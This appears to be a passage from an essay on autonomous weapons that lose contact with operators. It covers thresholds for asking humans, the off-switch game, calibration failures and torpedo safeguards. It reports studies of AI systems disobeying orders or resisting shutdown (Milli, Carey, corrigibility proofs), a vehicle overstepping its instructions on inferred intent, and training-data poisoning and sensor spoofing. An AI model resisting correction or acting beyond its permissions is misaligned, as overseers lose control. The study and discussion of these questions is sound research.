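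The commander in the story chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a forced detour adds more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle should notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails because there is no signal. The vehicle then takes the detour at once, on the grounds that the commander wanted to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The commander receives the notice partway through the detour and approves.

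In this story, losing contact gives the machine more freedom. Hepworth and colleagues present its choice as a fail-safe action at a higher level of autonomy, and compare it with the initiative an army expects from a good subordinate. The same reasoning would let an armed aircraft relax a limit on its targets because the commander clearly wanted the enemy stopped. It is easier to accept in the story, where the extra freedom is a short detour and the alternative is to leave a wounded soldier by a fallen tree. The story also ends well, so it doesn't show what would happen if the vehicle guessed wrong about the commander's wishes.

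Sahoo's framework restricts what an agent may do when it loses contact with its operator. In his example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and report to their operator every 15 minutes. If a drone misses a report, or the operator cannot confirm one, the drone may take only reversible actions until the two are synchronised again. The framework also calculates a control score from 0 to 1 using six measurements: whether the agent understands its instructions, whether corrections change its behaviour, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, how much of the irreversibility budget remains, how recent the last report is, and what share of the swarm still responds properly. The score equals the lowest of the six, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another.

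The score sets the level of restriction:

- **Above 0.8:** the mission continues normally.
- **From 0.6 to 0.8:** the operator checks more often.
- **From 0.4 to 0.6:** the agent may take only reversible actions.
- **From 0.2 to 0.4:** it may only protect itself and hold its position, and needs explicit authorisation for anything else.
- **Below 0.2:** it carries out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base.

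Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

In Sahoo's scenario, an enemy feeds in false sensor data at minute 23, making three drones believe an important target is near the crossing. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. At minute 28, the commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score drops to 0.58, and all the drones lose permission for irreversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the score recovers to 0.71 at minute 33 and 0.86 at minute 45.

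Every correction in this scenario depends on a working link. Without one, the machine has no new corrections whose effects it could measure and no new operator beliefs to compare with its own. The measurement that still changes when contact is lost is the time since the last report, so the score works much like an expiry timer. If that measurement falls steadily from 1 to 0 over an hour, an aircraft that last reported at minute 10 drops below 0.6 at minute 34 and loses permission to strike six minutes before the friendly troops arrive, as it would with a simple timer. The framework adds more when the link works and the operator can act on the other measurements. It also uses the same cut-offs for restricting and restoring permissions, so a score that hovers around 0.6 could cause the repeated switching between the two that hysteresis prevents.

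Sahoo's rule is hard to apply to the ground vehicle because it is unclear which of its actions count as "reversible". The vehicle could drive back from a detour, but a bleeding soldier would still have lost those minutes, and waiting by the tree would lose them too. An armed aircraft's strike is easier to classify because it is clearly irreversible. One machine could use both proposals if the commander allowed it more initiative in movement during silence and less in the use of force. Neither proposal has had a field trial. Hepworth and colleagues wrote a story to explain their concept, and Sahoo worked out his numbers by hand to show how the parts fit together.

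### What simulations have shown

The asymmetric rule is the part of this position with the most direct experimental evidence, and the results are mixed. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a version of it on simulated AI agents, with no weapons involved. At each step, the software calculated a readiness score as

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

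Each range of this score corresponded to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent dropped immediately to the level matching its new score. To rise one level, it needed three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current range. For comparison, a symmetric rule required three consecutive scores to move in either direction.

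Shihab and colleagues ran both rules on the same 100 simulated histories, each 100 steps long. Conditions worsened at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. When they worsened suddenly, the asymmetric rule cut authority in the same step, and the symmetric rule did so two steps later. The asymmetric rule also began restoring authority sooner, 10.7 steps after recovery began rather than 17.1. This may not be an advantage for a rule meant to recover cautiously. About 56% of its restorations came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% under the symmetric rule.

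When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the asymmetric rule's advantage largely disappeared. The rule cut authority in only four of the histories. Under it, agents held more authority than their readiness supported for, on average, about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the bad period, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. When conditions had worsened suddenly, the asymmetric rule's average was 0.8 steps.

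This rule reacts only to a large drop within one step. If the score falls from 0.62 to 0.26 in twelve steps of 0.03, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 although its score supports only level 1. A slow spoofing attack on an aircraft's navigation could exploit the same gap. The advice to "contract immediately" is therefore incomplete unless the designer also sets a minimum score below which permission ends, however slowly the score fell.

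Oktenli's rover has such a minimum and loses autonomy whenever its trust score falls below 0.6. He has built a simulator and designed seven experiments of at least 30 trials each. They include false sensor signals, a cut radio link and a full sequence of attack and recovery. But his description lists the robot's assembly and physical tests as unfinished. In his August essay, he asks weapons testers to run a similar experiment on real systems. They would record the permission state throughout a simulated attack and check whether it shrinks at the declared point, returns too early or flips when the interference comes in pulses.

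## When asking a human is worth the delay

Testers who record when a weapon's permissions shrink also need a standard for when that should happen. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to set one. An engineer assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and programs the machine to choose the option with the highest total.

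### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the aircraft over the corridor has found what its software classifies as an enemy armoured vehicle. It can strike, abort, or ask a human to confirm. The choice depends on seven quantities, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the machine's picture is right | 0.995 |
| B | gain from a right strike | 10 |
| L | loss from a wrong strike | 1,000 |
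| c | cost of asking, such as lost time or a revealed position | 0.5 |
| q | chance that an answer comes in time | 0.8 |
| h | chance that the human approves a right strike | 0.95 |
| f | chance that the human approves a wrong strike | 0.2 |

Aborting is worth 0, and the aircraft aborts if no answer comes. The expected value of continuing without asking is

pB − (1 − p)L.

This is above 0 only if p(B + L) > L, which means that acting beats aborting only if

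p > L/(L + B).

With these values the threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. At that point the gain from 100 right strikes cancels the loss from one wrong strike.

If the aircraft asks, it gains or loses something only when an answer arrives and the human approves. The expected value of asking is therefore

q[phB − (1 − p)fL] − c.

At p = 0.995, continuing yields 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, while asking yields 0.8 × (9.45 − 1) − 0.5 = 6.26. Asking is better because a human who answers stops four out of five wrong strikes, and preventing those is worth more than the right strikes lost when the human doesn't answer or refuses by mistake.

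The advantage of asking depends on the link. Once q falls below about 0.64, the aircraft scores higher by continuing, so jamming makes a confident aircraft more likely to act alone. The table shows how both boundaries move. Between them, asking is the best choice.

| Chance of an answer in time (q) | Abort if p is below | Act alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.9988 |
| 0.8 | 0.958 | 0.9966 |
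| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.9936 |
| 0.2 | 0.967 | 0.9911 |
| 0 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 |

As the link gets worse, the range of p in which asking is worth the delay narrows from both ends. If the link fails completely, the machine aborts at a p of 0.97 and strikes at 0.995. The threshold for striking without confirmation never drops below 0.990, so jamming cannot lead the machine to make a strike that would score worse than aborting, provided that the software's p is correct.

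Suppose the software reports 0.995 but the true figure is 0.9. Continuing then yields 9 − 100 = −91. Asking with q = 0.8 yields about −9.7, which is still worse than aborting because the human approves a fifth of the wrong strikes. If jamming lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6, the aircraft strikes without asking because it relies on the reported 0.995, and the expected result falls from −9.7 to −91.

The value of asking also depends on what the aircraft does when nobody answers. At p = 0.995 and q = 0.8, asking yields 7.25 if the aircraft strikes on silence, compared with 6.26 if it aborts, because unanswered requests no longer cancel correct strikes. If p is really 0.9, striking on silence lowers the value from −9.7 to about −28. An army will therefore prefer to abort on silence unless it trusts its software.

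### One scale for every loss

These calculations measure a destroyed tank and a dead farmer on the same scale. Setting L at 100 times B means accepting one wrong strike for every 100 right ones, even though the army gets the gain and the farmers, who have no say, may bear the loss. The scale also can't represent a law that forbids an attack, because a large enough B would outweigh any finite L.

L is also an average. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong strikes each do 100 units of harm, and the last one starts a war that does 90,100. The average is still 1,000 and the threshold is still 0.990. Someone who shares Scharre's fear of rare disasters would probably want a stricter threshold here than if every wrong strike did 1,000 units of harm.

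Scoring an abort as 0 assumes that leaving does no harm. If the aircraft is covering a retreat, aborting may score −100. Acting then beats aborting at any p above (1,000 − 100)/1,010, or about 0.891. At p = 0.9, a strike still scores −91, but aborting scores −100. People who agree on the formula can still disagree about the default because they describe different missions. Supporters of continuing tend to describe missions like this one, while supporters of stopping often describe patrols before a war has begun, when aborting does little harm.

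Someone has to choose these values before the flight. Kate Devitt's 2023 chapter on "advance control directives" compares this task to writing an advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would consult experts and study simulations, then authorise actions for situations that develop too quickly for a human to follow or too slowly for a human to stay alert. This gives them time to think about L, but they still have to foresee the situation in which the aircraft will use it.

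### The option not to answer

Engineers studied this kind of threshold in pattern recognition long before they applied it to autonomous machines. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an input (the "reject option"). Rejecting more inputs reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of r, the software should name a class only when its probability exceeds 1 − r. With r = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The software only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

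The same rule gives the threshold for the corridor. Compared with a right strike, aborting loses 10 and a wrong strike loses 1,010. The relative cost of rejection, r, is therefore 10/1,010, and the threshold, 1 − r, is 0.990. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, so an army could use a higher cost for an aircraft covering a retreat.

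*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best balance between errors and rejections only when the probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the software tends to be overconfident about armoured vehicles but not about trucks, engineers could require a higher probability for the armoured vehicle label, but they have to know about that tendency beforehand.

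*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous if it could belong to more than one known class, and novel if it differs from the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but can miss novel inputs. The software may give a friendly carrier of a type not in its training data a high probability of being enemy armour, and a threshold on p would then not stop the strike.

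### Asking as a third choice

A classifier can reject an input without accounting for what happens next. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added the option of asking the user. Horvitz's Microsoft program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

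Horvitz assigned a value to each action for the case where the user wanted help and the case where the user didn't. An unnecessary question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is usually worse than just doing it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants help falls between two thresholds, as in the table for the aircraft.

If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and closed. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it did part of the job by opening the calendar for the whole week. An aircraft that keeps tracking a vehicle without attacking makes a similar compromise.

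Users could also set LookOut's two thresholds themselves, without assigning values to outcomes. Horvitz points out that any such threshold still implies a set of values. A commander who lets an aircraft that has lost contact strike at a probability of 0.95 has in effect set L at 19 times B, even if no one has calculated it. LookOut's mistakes waste a few seconds of a user's time, so its success is weak evidence about thresholds for weapons.

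### When the human is slow to answer

LookOut's user was at the computer, but an operator may be busy or out of contact. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem with software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, helped a researcher arrange meetings and could tell the other attendees if the researcher would be late.

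The first version of Friday learned from past choices when to ask its user. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer while other people sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

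Scerri and colleagues concluded that neither waiting forever nor setting a fixed time limit works in general. In their model, the best plan depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how the chance of an answer changes over time, and how fast the harm from waiting grows. The machine should eventually take back control if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the advantage of a human decision.

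In the corridor example, the decision is worth 8.45 on average with a human answer and 4.95 if the aircraft strikes alone, a difference of 3.5. Suppose that each minute of waiting reduces this value by 0.5 and that an answer takes another five minutes on average, however long the aircraft has already waited. The expected loss from waiting is then 2.5, which is less than 3.5, so the aircraft should keep waiting. If the average rises to ten minutes, the expected loss is 5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile. During jamming, a long silence is a sign that no answer is coming, so the estimated remaining wait should rise as the silence continues.

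Friday could also postpone a meeting to allow more time for an answer. Scerri and colleagues found that this helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. An aircraft with an intermittent link could similarly gain time by shadowing the vehicle for a few minutes, but under constant jamming this would mostly burn fuel. Devitt describes a simpler arrangement on the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel. It runs itself on uneventful stretches and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision, so it needs a link at those moments.

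Scerri and colleagues report that their improved assistants ran for more than six months and made many thousands of sensible decisions. Their analysis suggested that most plans should end with the machine making the decision. The aircraft can decide to abort, so it can take back control without firing. The researchers also let users forbid particular actions, even if the calculation favoured them. An army could use the same kind of rule to forbid strikes near a hospital without human confirmation.

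### The off-switch game

An engineer can program an aircraft to ask for human confirmation, but AI safety researchers have studied whether a machine that works out its own best action would still have a reason to let a human overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering one action but doesn't know exactly what its value to a human, U, is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human choose.

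A perfectly reliable human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore never scores worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over the better of those two options is the smaller of

- the expected gain from the cases where U is positive, and
- the expected loss from the cases where U is negative.

For the aircraft at p = 0.995, the expected gain from striking is 9.95 and the expected loss is 5, so deferring to a human who is always right, with no delay or other downside, is worth 5 more than striking alone. As p approaches 1, meaning the strike is almost certain to be right, the expected loss and the advantage of deferring both approach 0.

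If the human makes mistakes, waiting can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

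Uncertainty makes the first term larger, while the second is the robot's expected loss if the human chose at random. In the corridor example, even if answers are free and instant, a machine whose estimate of p is above about 0.9994 has a higher expected score by that estimate if it doesn't ask, because the expected loss from its few errors is smaller than the loss from the 5% of right strikes that the human would refuse.

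Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. It was hard to correct when it was too certain and achieved little when it was too uncertain, so making the machine doubt everything would not solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the work to other kinds of human error.

### Mistaken humans and mistaken machines

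*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a human who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot infers from the orders what the human wants, then decides whether to obey. If its model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

The result changes when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues left some features the human cared about out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Similarly, if an aircraft's software has no category for farmers, it may treat an order to hold fire as the operator's mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model made it more obedient and did much less harm than leaving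 out relevant ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, engineers should "err on the side of obedience".

In one proposed test, the robot obeys its first orders, ten in the simulation, while the software checks how often the robot would have followed them based on its own model. If it would have disobeyed often, the model is probably missing something and the robot continues to obey. An aircraft could run this test while its link works, but the test can't reveal a missing feature that first matters after contact is lost.

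*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error in the software that scores outcomes. The error matters in half of all cases, so in 5% of cases the robot takes an action that reduces the result by 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the robot does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the human gives. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot follows the faulty software's calculation that it should carry on and doesn't obey the order.

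Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the robot always obeys an order to stop. The human can now get 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The danger returns if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, much as the aircraft in the earlier example flew behind a ridge. Carey therefore wants designers to find methods that stay safe as long as one small, verified module works, which is similar to Oktenli's separate check on weapon release.

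The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether deference based on uncertainty is a feature (Milli and colleagues) or a bug (Carey). For a weapon, disobeying an order to hold fire can do far more harm than disobeying an order to strike. Wrongly obeying an order to hold fire loses the gain of 10, while wrongly ignoring it can lose 1,000. An aircraft could therefore obey every order to hold fire but still refuse an order to strike when its camera detects a bus beside the target.

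### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. But in the corridor, only the aircraft can observe the vehicle, while headquarters may know where the friendly troops are. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases even a perfectly rational human should not always have the final word.

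In one example, an assistant has code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Running code written for 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running code written for 2.0 is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it asks only before running code written for 2.0 and runs the other code without asking, the average is 1.75.

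The assistant gains by acting alone because a mistake with old code carries a penalty of only 1. None of the aircraft's possible mistakes is that minor, so the example does not justify a strike without asking, but it does show the value of combining information. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can send the other everything it has observed, the receiver can make the decision alone without any loss. A request that includes the picture, the estimated position and the time of the sighting therefore gives the operator much more information for the decision than a plain request for approval.

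Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, made the best machine defer less often. They assume a rational human, a single decision and no penalty for asking. They also cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main findings of the original game hold only if human feedback carries no penalty. In the corridor example, asking carries a penalty of 0.5 and the answer may never arrive.

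Other replies add conditions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a machine of this type will shut down when it should if, among other things, it knows what the human has observed and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A cut-off aircraft fails the first condition because nobody can tell it about the friendly troops. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when humans reason imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch working only if the machine is uncertain, and warns against using learning software that ignores uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a machine that simply maximises expected reward on its own beliefs can disobey a shutdown command. In the paper's setting, shutdown is worth 0 and some catastrophic outcomes earn a positive score, much as the aircraft's software would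 count a destroyed friendly carrier as a success.

### What an army would have to measure

To set a real threshold, testers would first need to know p for the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. At a threshold of 0.990, they would have to distinguish a machine that is wrong once in 200 times from one that is wrong once in 100. In 1,000 independent trials, the first would make about five errors and the second about ten, but the second would still make five or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. The trials would also have to include friendly carriers and tractors arriving unannounced.

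They would have to measure p and q together, because the jamming that blocks an answer often comes with spoofing that feeds the machine false data. Suppose an attack lowers q to 0.5 and the true p from 0.995 to 0.99. If the software still reports p as 0.995, the aircraft strikes without asking, for an expected value of −0.1, when asking would have yielded 3.2. The enemy also controls q to some extent, so a figure from last month's exercise may be wrong today.

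Testers could estimate c in exercises by recording how often targets escape during the wait and how often a transmission reveals the aircraft. They could also measure h and f with operators who are tired and have several requests to answer. When L is large, f matters far more than h. With q at 0.8, increasing f from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the lowest p at which asking is better than aborting from 0.958 to 0.983, while lowering h from 0.95 to 0.8 raises it only to 0.965. Testers need to measure f on the software's high-confidence errors, because those are the ones that reach the operator.

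Trials cannot measure L or its ratio to B. An army could estimate how many people a wrong strike would kill, but commanders and governments have to decide how heavily to weigh those deaths against the benefit of destroying a tank. For an aircraft cut off from its operators, a ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 0.909, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 0.999. Two armies with the same aircraft and test results could therefore set different ratios, so that at a p of 0.95 one would let the aircraft strike and the other would make it abort.

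## Whether a machine can tell that it is mistaken

An army that sets its threshold for a strike at 0.990 still has to trust the aircraft's estimate of p, the probability that its assessment of the situation is correct. Nearly every rule that makes a machine restrain itself has the same weakness, because it works only if the software detects that something may be wrong. Such rules include dropping a goal when the reason for it no longer holds, asking for confirmation in doubtful cases, and giving up permissions when the data become unreliable. A timer is the main exception, because it runs out regardless of the software's assessment.

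### Why a confidence figure can mislead

Modern recognition software is usually a neural network, a program that adjusts a very large number of internal values during training until its answers match the labels people gave to example pictures. For each new picture, it computes a score z for every category it knows. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of one category = e^z for that category ÷ sum of e^z over all categories

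Suppose the aircraft over the corridor sorts objects into three categories, and its camera picks up a friendly carrier of a type that was not in its training pictures. It scores the carrier 7 for enemy armour, 2 for truck and 1 for tractor. The share for enemy armour is e⁷/(e⁷ + e² + e¹), or about 0.991, just above the strike threshold.

A score of 0.991 for "enemy armour" means only that this label fits the object much better than "truck" or "tractor" does. That is true of a friendly carrier, which has tracks and an armoured hull. But the software has no label for friendly carriers, and its scores must add up to 1 even when no label is correct.

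Softmax also throws away information about how good the fit is. If all three scores fall by 5, to 2, −3 and −4, the share for enemy armour is still 0.991, although the picture now matches every category far less well.

### Comparing confidence with results

To measure calibration, testers collect many judgements for which they know the right answer and group them by stated confidence. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of judgements that were right. A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between these two figures, weighted by group size.

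A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence in the judgements that lead to strikes. Suppose the software makes 1,000 judgements. In 900 of them its confidence averages 80%, and it is right 80% of the time. In the other 100 its confidence is 99.5%, but it is right only 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.095 = 0.0095, or less than one percentage point. But the aircraft strikes only when the software's confidence is above 99%, so all its strikes come from these 100 judgements, and one in ten is wrong. With the values used earlier, each of these strikes is worth −91 on average.

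Testing only the high-confidence group would expose this problem but could miss others. Suppose that 95% of the test scenes in that group show open desert, where the software is always right, and 5% show farmland, where it is right 90% of the time. Overall, it is right 99.5% of the time, which matches the confidence it reports. If the army then sends the aircraft over farmland, the software will be right 90% of the time but still report 99.5% confidence. Calibration therefore depends on the scenes as well as the software, so it can change even if the software stays the same.

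### Ordinary changes of scene

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses "brittleness" to mean a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions of the training data. Even a change that a person would consider irrelevant can cause it. In one of the paper's scenarios, software trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, the training pictures cover many climates, but the developers test and adjust the weapon only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the software more closely to Europe, so it may perform worse even in other landscapes it was trained on.

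The usual way of testing can miss this. Colijn and Podar explain that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. If every picture was taken in one valley in one summer, the test covers only those conditions, and even a score of 99% doesn't show how the software would do in winter or in the next valley. Colijn and Podar add that war itself changes the scene. For example, an army may adopt new uniforms that nobody has retrained the software to recognize.

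The clearest military case is Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in aerial and satellite images. ARI reports that its training images came mainly from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When the United States tried to use Maven to track refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the programme was of little use. Its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

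ARI concludes that targeting software moved to a new region will give confident but wrong answers. Maven's trouble in Ukraine is better evidence that the answers will be wrong than that they will be confident. ARI's account, which comes from a podcast interview, gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare Maven's confidence in Ukraine with its confidence in Afghanistan. If its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, users would have had a warning. The desert scenario illustrates the risk but includes no measurements. Neither source reports how often high-confidence judgements are wrong in a new place, which is what an army most needs to know about an aircraft that has lost contact with its operators.

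People also reviewed Maven's output and could see that it was poor, but no analyst can do this for an aircraft that has lost its link.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the software fails. If the software misjudges 1% of its possible views of a certain vehicle, and views come up by chance, it will be wrong about once in a hundred encounters. An enemy who can find and reproduce one of those views could make it fail almost every time, and accuracy measured in ordinary trials doesn't account for this. ARI points out that this danger exists wherever the same input reliably gives the same output, because a capable opponent can then study the system and plan around it.

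According to ARI, an enemy may interfere with recognition software by corrupting its training data, so that the finished software consistently confuses certain objects, or by altering objects in the field. In a demonstration of the second method, researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign with high confidence. ARI argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise attacks that fool an algorithm. This is plausible for the stop sign, which any driver could still read, but less so for corrupted training data, which ARI itself says an operator could not detect in real time.

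An unfamiliar vehicle may register as unusual data, but a good decoy or a spoofed satellite signal matches the data the software was designed to accept. An alarm triggered by unusual data may therefore fail to detect the most convincing deceptions.

### Old information and the Tomahawk

Information can also be correct when the software receives it but wrong by the time the software uses it. The anti-ship version of the American Tomahawk missile had this problem on every long flight. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile flew towards the place where its operators expected the target to be. Some distance before it got there, it began to weave from side to side, listening for enemy radar and searching with its own. It attacked once it had locked on to a ship.

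The missile had a range of 460 kilometres and flew at 880 kilometres an hour, so the longest flight took about 31 minutes. A ship moving at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time. If nobody knows which way it turned, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres. If the sighting was already 15 minutes old at launch, the circle grows to about 5,800 square kilometres, because the area increases with the square of the time.

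CIMSEC (2024), a forum on naval affairs, argues that the area of uncertainty around a warship should be compared with the area that the seekers of a whole salvo can search together. If they cover it well, the missiles can resolve much of the uncertainty themselves. This helps them find a ship but gives less assurance that it is the right one, since a wider search also takes in more merchant ships and neutral vessels. Listening for the warship's radar helps to tell them apart, unless the warship has switched it off.

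The US Navy retired this version in the early 1990s. A later Tomahawk, in service since 2004, can receive a new destination by satellite in flight, circle over an area and send back pictures. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* describes tests in which a unit tracking the target sends the missile an updated picture of its final approach, good enough in some circumstances to hit a moving target. All of these improvements need a working data link. If jamming cuts the link, the missile has only the information it had at launch, as the older version always did.

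Better sensors don't solve this problem on their own, because an old record looks normal except for its age. If the nearest friendly unit was 20 kilometres from the corridor when the aircraft lost contact, and its vehicles can travel at 40 kilometres an hour, then after 30 minutes the software could stop relying on the record that no friendly troops are present. This calculation doesn't help with the farmers, because they may live beside the road.

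### Sensors that fail together

A natural remedy is to add a second sensor and act only when both agree. If each sensor mistakes a friendly carrier for enemy armour 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something fools both sensors at once, such as smoke in front of two cameras. In the remaining cases each errs independently about 3.06% of the time, which keeps each sensor's total error at 5%. The chance that both are wrong is now

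0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

That is more than eight times the figure for independent sensors, although neither sensor has become worse. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely help, since the total can't fall below 2%. Tests of each sensor alone would show the same 5% in both situations, so testers have to expose the sensors to the same difficult conditions at the same time.

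*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that complex systems contain many shared connections of this kind, so it may be unclear which component has failed. An aircraft whose sensors disagree can then detect a problem but not tell which reading to discard. UNIDIR also notes that a failed system may keep working in a changed way instead of stopping.

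Independent checks require sensors that measure different things and software trained on different data. Two satellite receivers can accept the same false signal, and two recognition programs trained on the same pictures may both lack a category for friendly carriers. Land-attack Tomahawk missiles, for example, compare the height of the ground below with a stored map, and some also compare pictures of the ground with stored images. From the early 1990s they added satellite navigation. A false satellite signal doesn't change the measured height of the ground, so these sources can check one another. Over open water there is no terrain to compare, so this check is unavailable. The stored images can also go out of date.

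### The torpedo that sank the *Tang*

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine *Tang* was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait and had two torpedoes left. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew spent about an hour checking them. They partly withdrew both from their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes that kept them on course and confirmed that the steering moved freely. The first ran straight. The second turned sharply left as soon as it came out of the tube and began to circle back.

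The torpedo left a glowing wake, so the crew saw the mistake almost at once. The captain ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but the torpedo hit the stern about 20 seconds after it was fired. Nine men survived. The Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* records that the submarine had fired 24 torpedoes on that patrol, and that 22 hit enemy ships and one missed. The account of the sinking rests largely on what the captain wrote from memory about a year later, after his release from a prison camp, and nobody could examine the torpedo to learn what had failed.

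The torpedo's warhead armed after it had travelled about 200 yards, or 12 seconds, a distance measured by a small propeller turned by the water flowing past. Nothing in the torpedo compared its path with the position of the *Tang*, so the warhead armed normally on the way back to the submarine.

According to the Navy's report, another submarine, the *Tullibee*, probably sank in the same way seven months earlier, and engineers were developing a device to prevent circular runs. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, lists such a feature in the specification for a later torpedo, the Mark 35. In principle, the device needs only to detect that the torpedo has turned too far from its original course. It would have to get the heading from a source other than the steering gyroscope, or a single fault could disable both the steering and the device.

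Homing torpedoes needed more safeguards against hitting friendly vessels. Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes the Mark 24, which Allied aircraft dropped against submarines and which steered towards propeller noise. It could not tell a German propeller from a British one, so its designers made it stop homing whenever it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, which kept it away from Allied ships on the surface. They reversed the rule for a torpedo that submarines fired at surface escorts, making it stop homing below a set depth so that it would not attack the submarine that launched it.

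The depth limit also kept the Mark 24 from attacking enemy submarines on the surface, but the torpedo still sank 37 submarines. The limit didn't fully protect Allied ships. One homing torpedo chased the British carrier HMS *Biter*, and Allied aircraft didn't drop these torpedoes while working with surface ships.

These devices blocked an action whenever one simple measurement crossed a limit, without recognising the target or judging whether the torpedo was mistaken. The corridor's boundary could similarly protect people outside it. It can't protect the friendly carriers inside, because no single measurement separates them from enemy armour as clearly as depth separated a ship from a submerged submarine.

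### Real companies taken for a simulation

Unlike a torpedo, newer planning software can reason about its situation. Whether this helps it catch its own mistakes is partly an open question, and the Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier give some evidence on both sides.

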